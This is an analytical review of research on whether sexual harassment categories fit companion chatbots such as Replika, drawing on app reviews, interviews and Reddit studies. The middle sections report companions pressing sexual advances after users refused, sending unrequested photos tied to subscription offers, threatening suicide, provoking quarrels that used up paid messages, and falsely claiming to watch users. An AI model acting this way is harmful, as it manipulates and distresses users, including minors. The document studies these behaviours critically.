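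The claim that the questions covered every incident is also weaker because the interviews tested the categories only on cases that the researchers had already accepted as harassment. Of the 24 women who responded to the invitation, Gettman and Gelfand excluded 10 whose clients had shouted at them or been rude in ways unrelated to gender, which was reasonable in a study of sexual harassment. Two coders agreed on 84 percent of what they marked in the transcripts, and on 95 percent after going back to passages that one of them had overlooked. They were marking harassing behaviours, the women's responses and the consequences, so these figures do not show how well two people can sort incidents into Fitzgerald's categories.

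In the article's confirmatory analysis, a four-factor model fit the answers well, with a comparative fit index of .99 and a root mean square error of approximation of .06. The researchers had combined the questions into two groups per factor, which tends to improve the fit. Sexual coercion correlated at .70 with unwanted sexual attention but only at about .3 with each kind of gender harassment. The Iranian students' answers had much the same pattern.

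Clients have power because they control business. Gettman and Gelfand measured this power with five questions, including whether the woman's career would suffer if she lost the client and how much of her work depended on him. Women who reported more powerful clients also reported more harassment (a correlation of .38). Harassment was more weakly correlated with the proportion of clients who were men (.14). Both results come from a single survey in which women described their clients and their harassment at the same time, so they cannot establish that power caused the harassment. They fit the view that coercion depends on controlling something the target needs, whether or not the harasser is her boss.

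Harassment by clients still involves the woman's job, however. A client has power over her career, and "sleep with me or I will take my business elsewhere" is close to the original threat. Harassment by landlords is a better test, because tenants do not work for their landlords. Gettman and Gelfand cite research by Reed, Collinsworth and Fitzgerald (2005) in which the categories also held for the harassment of tenants. A landlord has power over a tenant's home instead of a job, and can evict the tenant or leave the heating broken.

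In a second study, Gettman and Gelfand surveyed 2,519 women at a chain of grocery stores. Half reported harassment by customers, and 40 percent reported harassment by people inside the company. The survey had only seven questions about customers, three on unwanted sexual attention and four on gender harassment. It had none on sexual coercion because the company considered those questions legally sensitive. The evidence on coercion by clients therefore comes only from the earlier survey, in which about 29 women, the 8 percent in the table, reported it.

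### Strangers in the street

Psychologists who study harassment by strangers define it as unwanted sexual attention in public, which is one of Fitzgerald's three categories. Women report stares, catcalls, whistles, groping and grabbing. Many experience this every month or week, and some every day. Sexual coercion, another of the categories, usually doesn't apply because a stranger in the street has no job, grade or contract to offer.

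The SEQ-W also includes questions about staring and unwanted touching, but other questions in its unwanted sexual attention category suit the street less well. Repeated requests for a date after a refusal depend on the two people meeting again, but a man who shouts from a car is gone in seconds. He probably does not expect a date, so his shout may be closer to an insult than a sexual advance. Treating all such behaviour as unwanted sexual attention makes the category easy to use in the street, but it hides the distinction between insults and sexual advances on which the category rests.

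The category of sexual coercion applies to little harassment by strangers. A stranger can threaten violence, but he has no continuing control over anything the woman depends on, and the bribes and reprisals in the SEQ-W have no obvious equivalent.

Research on young women has also linked harassment by strangers to self-objectification, the habit of seeing one's own body as an object for others to look at. The link appeared among women who ignored the behaviour, blamed themselves or treated it as harmless, but not among those who responded actively, for instance by confronting the man. This poses a problem for a definition based on appraisal, under which a woman who considers a catcall harmless has not experienced harassment. It does not refute the definition, because the data are correlational and a woman may call something harmless to cope with it.

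### The internet

Online harassment does not require the harasser and target to share a job or a physical place. Barak's *Sexual Harassment on the Internet* (2005) links it to features of online culture and technology that reinforce the behaviour. Fitzgerald's group had similarly put more weight on a workplace's tolerance of harassment than on the individual harasser.

Gender harassment and unwanted sexual attention need little change as categories online. A sexist insult under a woman's photograph is gender harassment, and a stranger who keeps sending her sexual messages is giving her unwanted sexual attention. In a survey of 1,216 undergraduates at a university in Taiwan, more than 30 percent had experienced some form of gender harassment online and more than 20 percent some form of unwanted sexual attention. The questions about touching and fondling do not apply online, so unwanted sexual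 attention there consists of words, pictures and persistence.

Sexual coercion can occur online when the harasser has leverage over the target. Someone who obtains a woman's intimate photographs, for example, can threaten to publish them unless she sends more. This fits Fitzgerald's category, except that no job is involved, because it combines an explicit threat with a sexual demand. The harasser's power comes from possessing the photographs rather than from a position of authority over her.

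Researchers have also borrowed definitions of online harassment from work on bullying. In *New Frontiers*, Slaughter and Newman review that history and argue for dropping parts of the bullying definitions. They consider research on workplace and sexual harassment a better model. Their argument supports starting from a scheme such as Fitzgerald's, but it does not settle whether three categories are enough.

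### Whether people take online harassment less seriously

Foresta, Tonei and Vecchi (2026), in *Context and the Perception of Harm*, tested whether people regard the same behaviour as milder online. If they do, researchers cannot assume that a category of harassment is as serious online as it is offline. In the study, 602 adults in the United Kingdom each read four short descriptions of sexual harassment. The descriptions varied at random in the setting (the street or a direct message on social media), the victim's gender (man, woman or non-binary) and the type of harassment (explicit comments, or explicit images or exposure).

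On average, people rated online incidents 0.39 points less serious on a seven-point scale, a drop of about 7 percent. Their willingness to report the incident to someone in authority fell by 0.67 points, or 13 percent. They also preferred lighter punishments for online incidents, with support for a prison sentence about 12 percentage points lower and support for a verbal warning about 15 points higher.

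The average combines very different results for the two types of harassment. For explicit comments, the online setting reduced perceived seriousness by only about 0.1 points, too little to distinguish from no effect, and left willingness to report almost unchanged, though anger at the perpetrator fell by about 0.2 points. For images and exposure, perceived seriousness fell by almost 0.7 points and willingness to report by about 1.3.

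Foresta and colleagues describe this as more lenient judgement of identical conduct, but only the comments were nearly identical in the two settings. In the other case, a stranger on the street exposed himself in front of the victim, while online an anonymous user sent explicit pictures. The researchers acknowledge that these are the closest equivalents and not the same act. A man who exposes himself a few feet away may also be about to attack, whereas a picture poses no such immediate danger. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people judge a picture less severely than an exposure in person, but much weaker evidence that they excuse behaviour simply because it happens online.

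The discount was larger among men, most clearly for anger. It was about the same whether or not respondents had experienced online harassment or knew someone who had. Foresta and colleagues think this points to a shared belief that online behaviour matters less, rather than a lack of information about its effects, but they acknowledge that their design cannot separate the two explanations.

A companion chatbot's sexual messages most resemble the explicit comments, for which the setting made little difference. The comparison is loose because the respondents judged a stranger's behavior toward someone else, while a chatbot user judges a character they may have talked to for months. None of the descriptions involved a bribe, a threat or a sexist insult without sexual content, so the experiment provides no evidence about sexual coercion and little about gender harassment.

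### A new source of leverage and a human harasser

Unwanted sexual attention has been the easiest category to apply in new settings because it requires only an advance that the target does not want. Gender harassment has also been easy to apply, although the listed behaviours have to suit the setting, as with the clients who refused to work with women. Researchers could apply the category of sexual coercion to professors, clients and landlords because each controlled something the target needed, but it fitted the passing stranger badly because he had no such control. Applying it to a companion app requires showing that the user's access to something the app controls depended on sexual cooperation.

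In all these settings the harasser was a person, including the anonymous user in the British experiment. When Gettman changed "supervisor or coworker" to "client or customer", the rest of each question still made sense, because a client can want sex, resent a refusal and take revenge for it. The questions about bribes and retaliation assume such motives, as does the distinction between a come-on and a put-down. A chatbot can write the same message about the hotel room, but the earlier studies don't help determine whose advance it would be.

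## What users report companion chatbots doing

Most of the evidence about harassment by companion chatbots comes from people who chose to complain in public. The largest collection covers a single app, Replika. Studies published in 2026 use interviews, chat excerpts and Reddit posts to cover many more apps, but they involve fewer people or treat harassment as one of several problems.

### From 154,315 reviews to 800 complaints

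Namvarpour and colleagues collected 154,315 Google Play reviews of Replika from 2017 to 2023. They filtered these by length and sentiment, which left 35,105 negative reviews and excluded any favourable reviews that mentioned an unwanted advance.

The researchers looked for online sexual harassment, which they defined as unwanted or unwelcome sexual behaviour on a digital platform, through content such as messages or images, that makes a person feel offended, humiliated or intimidated. Like Fitzgerald's definition, theirs includes the target's reaction. But it covers only sexual behaviour, so the collection cannot show how common non-sexual gender harassment is.

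Two annotators applied the definition to 500 reviews and agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.994. The researchers then gave the same reviews to two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. In the prompt, they repeated the definition, gave unsolicited flirting and inappropriate sexual texts as examples, and asked for a 1 if the reviewer complained of such behaviour by Replika and a 0 if not. Agreement with the annotators was 0.799 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.837 for GPT-4 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of the measure for more than two coders. GPT-4 cost much more, so the researchers ran the full set through GPT-3.5 Turbo, which flagged 1,040 reviews. The annotators read them all and rejected 240, or 23 percent, which left 800.

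This check removed false alarms but could not recover complaints the model had missed. The model left 34,065 reviews unflagged, and the annotators had read only those in their sample of 500. If the model missed one complaint in every hundred unflagged reviews, the collection is missing about 340 complaints.

The sample offers only limited reassurance, because it must have been much richer in complaints than the full set. Two coders who disagree about one review in 500 have an observed agreement of 0.998. For kappa to come out at 0.994, their chance agreement must be about 0.67:

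(0.998 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67) ≈ 0.994

Chance agreement is that low only if roughly a fifth of the test reviews are harassment complaints, whereas the model flagged 3 percent of the full set. Testing a classifier on a batch with many complaints is sensible, but the agreement score combines missed complaints with false alarms, so it can't be used to estimate how many complaints the model missed in the other reviews.

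The 800 complaints make up about 0.5 percent of all the reviews collected and 2.3 percent of the negative ones. Neither figure measures the share of users whom Replika harassed, because most people who use an app never review it and those who do are self-selected. Anger may prompt some users to write a review, while others delete the app without writing one. Negative reviews also cover more ordinary complaints. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five companion apps, included a small hand-checked set of reviews in which performance problems were the most common subject. It notes that people often use negative reviews to ask for technical help.

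Drexel University, where the researchers work, announced that "22% of users" had experienced persistent disregard for their boundaries. The 22% refers to 177 of the 800 complaints, which is about 0.1% of all the reviews. The university made the same mistake with the figures for unwanted photos and pressure to upgrade.

Google Play reviews also lack the writer's gender, age and background, so the Replika data cannot show whether women received more advances than men or minded them more. Researchers who study workplace harassment have always examined who the targets are, and much of their work concerns women.

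### The seven contexts

Namvarpour and colleagues gave every complaint at least one of seven codes for the context of the harassment.

| Context code | Reviews | Share of the 800 | What reviewers described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent misbehaviour | 177 | 22.1% | Repeated sexual talk or advances, in some cases after the user had said no |
| Unwanted photo exchange | 106 | 13.2% | Unrequested sexual pictures, or requests for pictures of the user |
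| Seductive marketing scheme | 93 | 11.6% | A romantic or sexual approach followed by an offer of a paid subscription |
| Breakdown of safety measures | 85 | 10.6% | Advances that continued despite downvotes, commands to stop or a non-romantic relationship setting |
| Early misbehaviour | 79 | 9.9% | Sexual talk within the first messages or days |
| Inappropriate role-play interaction | 23 | 2.9% | Disturbing scenes, including some that sexualised minors |
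| Unspecified harassment incident | 317 | 39.6% | Sexual or abusive behaviour without enough detail to place it |

These codes record when a chatbot made an advance, how it did so, and what failed to prevent it. They do not correspond to Fitzgerald's three categories, so calculating totals for those categories would require going back to the reviews.

The 177 reviews labeled "persistent" also include complaints that don't mention a refusal. The codebook defines the label as persistent actions that are deemed inappropriate, and it doesn't require that the user first refuse. One reviewer reported an attempt at sex after "no several times", while another complained only that Replika constantly asked for sex.

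A review could be coded under more than one context, but at most 80 of the 800 complaints were, since the seven counts add up to 880. This is surprising, because many of the published examples would fit two. One reviewer's new companion sent blurred underwear photos "for money", which are both unwanted pictures and a sales pitch. Another had paid for the romantic partner setting and then objected to assaults written as role-play. Namvarpour and colleagues present that complaint as a failure of safety measures, although it also concerns role-play. Most reviews may have been too short to support a second code, or the annotators may have tended to record only the most prominent feature. In either case, the counts are better read as minimums, and Replika may have narrated sexual acts in more than the 23 cases coded as role-play.

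In the largest group, 317 reviews, the user clearly objected to sexual or abusive behaviour, but the annotators could not identify the context. In one, the user wrote only that the app should stop "abusing sexually", which is too little detail for any coding scheme to classify further. Of the other 483 reviews, which had some usable detail, 37 percent described persistent misbehaviour.

Six other codes cover concerns and reactions. The most common, with 111 reviews, combines worries about privacy with worries about children. Some of these reviewers wrote that Replika told them it was watching through the camera or had recorded them. The researchers think the model made these claims up. A false claim of surveillance can frighten someone without containing an advance or an insult, and it does not obviously fit any of the three categories.

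The other five codes are smaller:

- 39 reviewers had wanted a friend or therapist and were disappointed.
- 24 wrote that sexual behaviour had spoiled the support they came for.
- 21 identified themselves as minors, and they more often expressed disgust than fear.
- 21 criticised the company.
- 20 preferred an earlier version of the app.

Users' reactions range from finding Replika "weird" to having panic attacks and sleepless nights. The severe reactions easily meet the appraisal part of Fitzgerald's definition. However, the reviews are self-reports of a few lines each, so they cannot establish how long the distress lasted or what else contributed to it.

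Two of the researchers' methods affect anyone who wants to re-sort the complaints. Only one person coded more than half of the 800, because the second annotator coded only the samples used to test agreement. The researchers also reworded the reviews they published so that nobody could trace them to their writers with a search engine, which may have removed distinctions that depend on exact wording.

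*Uncovering Contradictions in Human-AI Interactions* (Razi and Namvarpour, 2024), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, reached compatible conclusions. It examined harassment complaints in Replika's Google Play reviews as conflicts between what users wanted and how the app worked. One conflict was that users were expected to train the AI themselves, which they found unrealistic. The study used the same source of complaints, so it adds an interpretation more than independent evidence.

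### Complaints about Replika since 2017

Reviewers have complained of sexual harassment since Replika's first year on Google Play, when the chatbot relied more on lines written by people. Namvarpour and colleagues plotted the complaints as a share of each month's reviews, from September 2017 to October 2023, and compared the curve with changes to the app.

Luka began generating replies with OpenAI's GPT-2 model in March 2020 and gained early access to GPT-3 that June. Complaints increased during this period. The researchers suggest that generated text was displacing scripted lines, although the pandemic was also bringing in many new users. Replika stopped using GPT-3 around January 2021. Its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said that by August it was running its own version of GPT-2, adjusted in response to user feedback.

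Complaints rose more sharply around September 2022. According to an update log compiled by users, Replika's characters could now send selfies, though at first only female characters could send erotic ones. Male characters could do so from December, when complaints peaked at 2.97 percent of the month's reviews. (The study's text dates this peak to December 2023, but that is two months after its data end and must be an error for December 2022, because the text places the peak immediately before the press took up the story.) Drexel's announcement links the increase in complaints about photos to a feature introduced in 2023, but the study's timeline puts the first selfies several months earlier.

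Journalists covered the complaints in January 2023. One article in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about harm from AI, said that users had complained of unwanted attention for almost two years. It also said that many of the one-star reviews on Apple's App Store were from the previous month, and that some users of the free version had encountered sexual behaviour too. Another article there reported about a dozen one-star reviews that objected to advances, among mainly positive ratings. Both articles relied on the same Vice report, so they are not separate investigations. The Google Play data are better evidence of when the problem began, and they date it to 2017.

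The OECD's *Replika AI Companion App Accused of Unsolicited Sexual Advances and Harassment* (2023), an entry in its AI incident monitor, lists minors and survivors of sexual assault among the people affected. An AI wrote the summary, and the OECD states that the monitor does not represent its official views. The 21 reviewers who said they were minors are stronger evidence that minors were affected. The Replika study's 13 codes do not cover whether a reviewer had survived an assault.

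In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority prohibited Replika from using Italian users' personal data, citing risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. The Mozilla Foundation's *Replika*, a consumer guide to the app's privacy, reports that the authority objected to the "absence of an age-verification mechanism". Luka, Replika's developer, restricted erotic role-play, and the share of reviews with harassment complaints fell significantly.

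This drop is some of the best evidence that the company's choices affected the behaviour, but it probably overstates the improvement. Many users were furious about the restriction. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* described them as grieving for "lobotomized" companions and reported a huge spike in one-star reviews on Google Play. Such a spike lowers the share of reviews that complain of harassment, even if the number of complaints stays the same. If 30 of a month's 1,000 reviews complain of harassment, the share is 3 percent, but if users post another 2,000 reviews about lost role-play, it falls to 1 percent.

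The rise in late 2022 is similarly hard to explain. Press coverage cannot have caused it, because the rise came first. However, the first of the two press articles also noted a recent increase in Replika's advertising, so new users with different expectations may have arrived at about the same time as the selfies. The monthly shares cannot separate the two effects.

Luka later restored sexual content, but only for legacy users, according to the Mozilla Foundation. Within a few months, the app had drawn angry reviews both for making sexual advances and for refusing to have sex. A one-star rating could be a complaint about either, so researchers have to read the text of the review.

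### Sixteen young adults and their chat excerpts

Reviews describe conversations from memory, usually in a sentence or two. Chen and Hiniker (2026) obtained some actual conversations for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. They interviewed 16 people, eight of them women, who were in a romantic relationship with an AI companion or had been in one between the ages of 18 and 25. The participants came from seven countries and had used 14 systems between them, including Replika, Character.AI, Nomi, the Chinese app Maoxiang, and general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

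Each interview took about an hour and covered how the relationship had developed, including any conflicts. Participants could then add screenshots of their chats to an online board with 13 prompts about key moments, such as a conversation at bedtime. Thirteen did, one of whom offered an entire chat history. Chen and Hiniker developed their categories from this material rather than starting from a definition of harassment.

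They found three broad patterns in the companions' behaviour. The first was manufacturing intimacy, for instance by declaring love early or claiming to be real. The second was fostering co-dependency, as when a companion asked again and again for reassurance. The third was violating relational boundaries, which took three forms:

- **Possessiveness, aggression and coercion.** One companion criticised a woman's dress and, when she tried to leave, threatened suicide. Another sent jealous notifications while a woman was visiting her boyfriend.
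- **Unwanted sexualisation.** Two women said that their companions kept making conversations sexual. Both had objected, and the behaviour continued or soon resumed.
- **Baiting.** Companions accused users of infidelity or started quarrels. One woman found that the arguments used up her free messages, after which she had to pay for more.

Only unwanted sexualisation clearly resembles the Replika complaints. The researchers who selected those complaints included only reviews that described sexual behaviour, so they would have excluded one about a jealous or insulting companion. Chen and Hiniker had no such filter, and they found controlling behaviour without sexual content as well as sexual advances. The nonsexual cases are difficult to classify in a scheme derived from sexual harassment, because a threat of suicide may be coercive without demanding sex.

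The study also shows how much the classification depends on the user's reaction. One man set up a scene in which he and his ChatGPT companion slept in separate rooms. The companion came in anyway and got into his bed. Their romance had not yet begun, but Chen and Hiniker do not quote him as objecting, and they treat the episode as manufactured intimacy. For a user who wanted to keep the rooms separate, the same message could have been a boundary violation. Another man had chosen Kindroid because it could produce explicit images.

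Chen and Hiniker do not say how many participants experienced each form of boundary violation. All the examples they give come from four women, who used Character.AI, Maoxiang and the companion app Bimobimo. None involves Replika, so they are evidence that the problem extends beyond one company. But with 16 participants, the study cannot establish that women are more often the targets or that some apps are worse than others. Participants also chose which excerpts to share and may have left out the most embarrassing conversations. Because some had already written publicly about their relationships, the sample may overrepresent the most dramatic ones.

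### Interviews and Reddit posts about other apps

*Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) also supports the finding that unwanted content occurs on several platforms. The researchers interviewed 20 adults recruited from Reddit communities about AI companionship, who had used companions for four months to five years. Their apps included Replika, Nomi, Kindroid and Character.AI. Some participants described unsolicited sexual content, sexual violence, harassment and threats of physical violence.

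Eom and colleagues distinguish ordinary annoyance from conditions that might cause injury later, such as growing dependency, and from harm that has already occurred, which is where they place unsolicited content. Fitzgerald's categories don't include this judgement about consequences. But the interviews probably miss many of the people who were most put off, because participants needed repeated or sustained use, and someone who deleted a companion app after its first advance would not have qualified.

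*Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026), a much larger study, used Reddit posts that people had written for one another. The researchers began with nearly 1.4 million posts from 60 communities and kept only those in which the writer clearly disclosed a romantic or sexual relationship with an AI companion. This left 3,292 posts by 2,817 people, written between July 2017 and August 2025. An algorithm assigned each post to one topic, and the researchers then named the topics and grouped them into five themes.

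One theme, risky and undesired bot behaviour, contains 665 posts, or 20.2 percent. This figure is not a rate of harassment, because the theme also includes companions that forgot a user's name, talked nonsense, became depressed or seemed to have a will of their own. Many users reported unsolicited or exaggerated sexual advances, but others complained that a companion had lost its sexual interest in them. Each post could have only one topic, so some accounts of harassment may also be in other themes. The two largest themes were technical problems, with 1,022 posts, and platform rules, with 847. Many of the posts about platform rules objected to filters that blocked erotic role-play.

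The way Chang and colleagues selected posts explains part of the difference from the Replika reviews. They looked for people who described a romance with a chatbot, so someone who wanted only a friend and received an advance would rarely qualify. Such people are prominent in the Google Play reviews. Neither collection represents users in general. Razi worked on both studies, but the posts come from a different population, and most of the writers posted only once.

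Teenagers' posts in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* also describe chatbots that continued their advances after an explicit refusal. These posts match the complaints of adult Replika users, and the teenagers who wrote them were engaged in role-play.

In role-play, it can be especially hard to tell a violation from something the user requested. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* examined 2,468 descriptions that people had written to create characters on Character.AI. Many of the characters designed for intimate role-play involved violence or an imbalance of power, often with a dominant man and the user in the weaker position. These descriptions show that threatening or possessive conduct can be part of the fiction a user has chosen, but they do not record what the chatbots went on to write. One Reddit user in the study by Chang and colleagues had listed "possessive" among a character's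 traits, then asked for help when he became "rapey" and would not let the user's character leave his house. The user still wanted him to be possessive, but in a healthy way.

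## Who the harasser is: intent, power and responsibility

In a hypothetical case, Maya downloads a companion app, leaves it on the free "friend" setting and names her character Sam. On the first evening she tells Sam that she has a boyfriend and only wants someone to talk to. On the third evening Sam writes that he can't stop thinking about her and would love to show her how he feels. The app then offers her a subscription that unlocks romantic conversation.

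If a colleague had sent that message, its author would be obvious, but with a companion chatbot the author could be the character, the model that generated the character's words, or the company that designs and sells the app.

### Character, model and company

Sam is a fictional character. Within the fiction he is attracted to Maya, as Romeo is to Juliet, and a reader can tell this from the words alone. Designers work to make such feelings convincing by encouraging users to suspend their disbelief about a companion's emotions and desires, which Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) call designing for believability in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*. Sam's desire is therefore part of the product, but Sam does not exist outside the fiction, so he could not have held back and cannot apologise.

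The model is software that calculates which words are likely to come next. Luka, the maker of Replika, told Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, that its model analyses each message a user sends and generates a reply based on the latest messages in the conversation. The Garante summarises this explanation in its decision against the company, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). In an app that works this way, Maya's remark about her boyfriend two evenings earlier may not have influenced what Sam wrote.

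Luka also said that users could mark a reply with one of six reactions, including "love" and "offensive", and rate a conversation as happy, neutral or sad. It said that it removed names and other identifiers, shuffled short snippets of the conversations, and used the results to fine-tune the model. Such training makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of replies that people have rated well, which might be called a goal but is not a sexual desire for Maya.

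Other users also influence what Sam writes through their ratings. One Replika reviewer, quoted by Namvarpour and colleagues, reasoned that if the app learns from its conversations, "people have changed this AI into a big pervert". This is possible under the system Luka describes, since the model may flirt more with everyone if users who enjoy flirtation mark it "love". But Luka chose which reactions to collect and how to use them. It told the Garante that it also used the data to develop filters against inappropriate replies.

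The people in a company can have intentions in the ordinary sense. Those behind Maya's app want her to subscribe, and they wrote the offer and set the price. It is harder to tell from outside whether they also arranged the flirtation. At the seventh message, a Replika character invited one reviewer, a new user, to view blurred lingerie pictures because it "missed" them. That looks scripted, although a model trained on romantic conversations could produce the same line unaided. Luka told the Garante that it did not use conversations for advertising or marketing, but that statement concerned personal data and does not settle whether the app timed its offers to follow a flirtatious message.

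### The argument that nobody harassed Maya

A sceptic could accept all of these facts and still deny that Maya experienced sexual harassment. The argument has four premises:

1. Sexual harassment is something that one agent does to another.
2. To harass someone, an agent must intend a sexual approach or an insult, or at least be capable of understanding that the behaviour is unwelcome.
3. Sam does not exist, and the model has no such intention or understanding.
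4. The company's staff are capable of understanding, but they did not write to Maya and wanted only her money.

If all four are true, nobody harassed Maya. She has a faulty or tasteless product, and "AI-induced sexual harassment" is a metaphor.

Namvarpour and colleagues accept premise 3, writing that AI lacks genuine understanding of social norms, emotional cues and consent. Anyone defending the term therefore has to reject one of the other premises.

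Premise 2 conflicts with the appraisal definition, which depends on how the recipient judges the behaviour, not on the harasser's motive. A man who thinks his compliments are charming may still have harassed a colleague who complains about them. American law is similar. The 1980 guidelines, as Fitzgerald and colleagues summarise them, prohibit behaviour that has the effect of creating a noxious workplace, so an innocent purpose is not a complete defence.

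A sceptic could reply that the charming colleague was at least capable of understanding. A parrot that repeats obscene remarks to every woman who enters an office can't understand them, and nobody would accuse it of harassment. But the women would still hear sexual remarks every day, and they would want to know who kept the parrot at reception after the first complaint. Pornography on an office wall is a standard example of gender harassment even though a poster has no intentions, and there too one can ask who hung it and who left it up.

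This also weakens premise 4. Whether the company's staff wrote to Maya depends on how the app produced the line. Replika relied more on lines written by people in its first year. If an employee had scripted Sam's message for any user who reached the third evening, a human would have written the advance. Since Maya would read the same words either way, it would be odd to call the scripted message harassment and the generated one harassment only metaphorically. The profit motive does not change this, because a salesman who flirts with reluctant customers to earn his commission is still making advances.

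Appraisal alone is too broad a test, however. Someone may find an explicit pop-up advertisement offensive and upsetting, but few people would call it sexual harassment. Sam's message differs from the advertisement because it is addressed to Maya, continues a conversation with her, and crosses a limit she stated. A coder can identify those features in the text without knowing anyone's state of mind.

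The sceptic is right that coders cannot ignore intent altogether, because Fitzgerald's distinction between a come-on and a put-down depends on it. A coder who looks for the model's aim will find nothing to record, and one who looks for the company's aim will classify Sam's message as advertising. The most workable rule is to use the character's aim as a reader of the conversation would understand it, which does not require attributing desires to software. Under that rule, Sam's message is an advance, and it belongs under unwanted sexual attention because Maya did not want it. The coder can record the subscription offer separately as the company's act.

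### How far the harm is alike

Namvarpour and colleagues hold that harassment by AI differs from online harassment by people in intent, agency and accountability, but that having a non-human perpetrator does not lessen the emotional toll. The reviews partly support this. The disgust, anger and fear they express are also common among people harassed online by other people, so the harm is similar in kind. Without a comparison group, the study cannot show that it is equally severe.

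They contrast human and AI intent too sharply. They describe human harassers as consciously seeking to intimidate, offend or exert power, which leaves out men who think they are being charming. They attribute the AI's behaviour to biased algorithms, flawed training data and design failures that "inadvertently" cause harm. This is a fair description of the model but a doubtful one of the company, because 93 of the 800 complaints concerned a romantic or sexual approach followed by a subscription offer, and many of those reviewers thought the company had planned it.

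They list developers, platform operators and the underlying models as potentially liable, but they clearly favour holding developers responsible. They compare companies that blame a chatbot's autonomy with online harassers who hide behind anonymity. Including the model weakens their case, since a model cannot pay compensation or decide to change its training, and a company could blame the model to excuse itself.

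Knox and colleagues write about "harmful traits" of AI companions, a term that does not require a harasser. They say a companion harms someone who is worse off overall than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one, even if nobody meant any harm. Under this definition, the app harmed Maya if a better-designed one would have spared her the message and left her better off.

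The same researchers define deception differently, as being led to believe something false by another's "willful misrepresentation". Much of the dispute over "AI-induced sexual harassment" is about whether harassment requires only a cause and a victim, as harm does, or also requires intent, as deception does. Under the appraisal definition, harassment is closer to harm.

Talking about traits usefully directs attention to causes that designers can change, such as training data and commercial incentives, though Knox and colleagues present most of these causal links as hypotheses for others to test. Their term is also much broader than sexual harassment. It covers a companion whose relationship with the user has no natural end, which is a problem even if the companion never flirts.

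### Who has power over whom

Maya appears to have complete power over Sam. She named him, and she can rate his replies, change his settings or delete him. No employee has that much control over a manager. If a harasser had to outrank the target, Sam could not harass Maya.

Research on workplaces and universities shows that a harasser does not need more formal power than the target. Cantrell (2018) defines contrapower harassment as harassment of a person with more formal power by someone who seems to have less, as when a student harasses a lecturer. Cantrell traces research on the subject to a call for it by the psychologist Katherine Benson nearly 35 years earlier.

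*Contrapower Sexual Harassment*, published in the journal *Sex Roles*, reports two surveys, one of students and one of professors. Almost a third of the 158 students said they had sexually harassed a professor at least once, and over half of the 209 professors reported at least one incident of harassment by students. The samples are small and "at least once" is a low threshold, but the students' admissions make it difficult to dismiss the professors' reports as oversensitivity.

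Promotion does not protect women either. In *Sexual Harassment, Workplace Authority, and the Paradox of Power* (2012), McLaughlin, Uggen and Blackstone found that, among about 300 American women in their thirties, supervisors had higher rates of harassment than other workers. One explanation is that some men see a woman in authority as a threat and harass her to assert power over her.

Harassment therefore never strictly required formal rank, and Maya's control over Sam does not rule it out. But power may still matter. A male student who propositions his professor has less authority in the university, but he may draw on men's higher status outside it. In the university surveys, male and female professors reported similar rates of harassment by students, but the psychological effects were worse for the women. Sam has no social standing outside the app, so any power behind his message must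 come from the company's control of the app or from Maya's attachment to him.

The company controls how much Sam remembers, how he behaves and what he costs. Luka used this kind of control in early 2023, when it cut off access to Replika from Italy and, elsewhere, limited sexual conversations to people who had been active on 1 February. Users could object to these changes but not reverse them.

Even the buttons that seem to control a character may mainly send feedback to the company. Luka told the Garante that reactions went into a pool of shuffled data used to adjust the model. If a click did nothing else, marking a message "offensive" was more like answering a survey than telling the character to stop. This could explain why some reviewers saw no effect from repeated downvotes. Namvarpour and colleagues call such features an "illusion of control". That is a reasonable description of the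 cases in their data, but the data may underrepresent people whose downvotes worked, since they had less reason to complain.

Attachment can make it harder to delete a companion. Knox and colleagues cite reports of Replika users who felt guilt and shame about deleting or neglecting a companion, and of companions that described themselves as hurt or afraid at the prospect. They also reproduce a Reddit post from about 2022 by a user who felt negligent for having created a Replika whose existence seemed to depend on their conversations. If the companion makes an unwanted advance, leaving is difficult for a user like this because it would feel like abandoning a friend. Maya has known Sam for only three evenings and can probably delete him without much regret.

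Reviews rarely contain enough information to distinguish the two situations. Namvarpour and colleagues illustrate how reliance on Replika can override unease by quoting a reviewer with anxiety who "was gonna use" the app to vent. The wording suggests that this person had barely begun to rely on it, and the reviewer also wrote "I hate the app". Long interviews or chat histories would be better evidence of dependence.

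Rank still affects what an advance means. Fitzgerald and colleagues observed that sexual attention from a supervisor who can hire, fire and promote is implicitly coercive, even without a threat. Sam's message is coercive in this way only if Maya believes she will lose something by ignoring it, as she might if the app put ordinary friendship behind the same paywall.

### The company as a tolerant employer

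Fitzgerald's group gauged an employer's tolerance of harassment by asking three questions, about the risk of complaining, the company's response and the penalty for the harasser. The same questions can be asked about a companion app's record.

Complaining about Replika was not very risky, because reviewers had no job to lose. It is less clear whether Luka took complaints seriously. They began in 2017, but the clearest response came only in February 2023, after press coverage and the Italian order. The delay is consistent with an organisation that tolerates harassment, but also with poor monitoring, since these complaints were always a small share of the reviews. One reviewer accused Luka of having "used sex to sell your app and then denied it".

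Penalties make little sense when there is no employee to discipline, but Luka could retrain the model, filter its replies or withdraw a feature. Any of these changes would affect every user at once, which gives Luka more control over the chatbot than any employer has over its staff. Namvarpour and colleagues point out that one AI system can also make unwanted advances to thousands of people at the same time.

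The comparison with a tolerant employer may therefore understate the company's responsibility. An employer who ignores complaints fails to restrain someone else, while a companion app's developer built the chatbot users are complaining about. If the developer also profits from the chatbot's advances, it is more like a restaurant owner who tells the waiters to flirt because flirting increases the bill.

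It is uncertain whether Luka rewarded sexual engagement in this way. Knox and colleagues include commercial incentives and poorly chosen training goals among the likely causes of harmful traits, and give the example of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot that its developers explicitly optimised for engagement. The evidence for Replika is indirect. Luka sold romantic features, and reviewers described advances that led to offers. Internal records of what the company measured, such as a test of whether flirtation increased subscriptions, would be much stronger evidence than more reviews.

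### What regulators have decided about Luka

Italy has taken the most far-reaching action against Luka. In June 2023, four months after the Garante issued its emergency order, Luka offered to prevent all sexual conversations in Italy. It proposed a free version and a paid version with romantic but no sexual content, and said that payment card details would provide a further check on users' ages.

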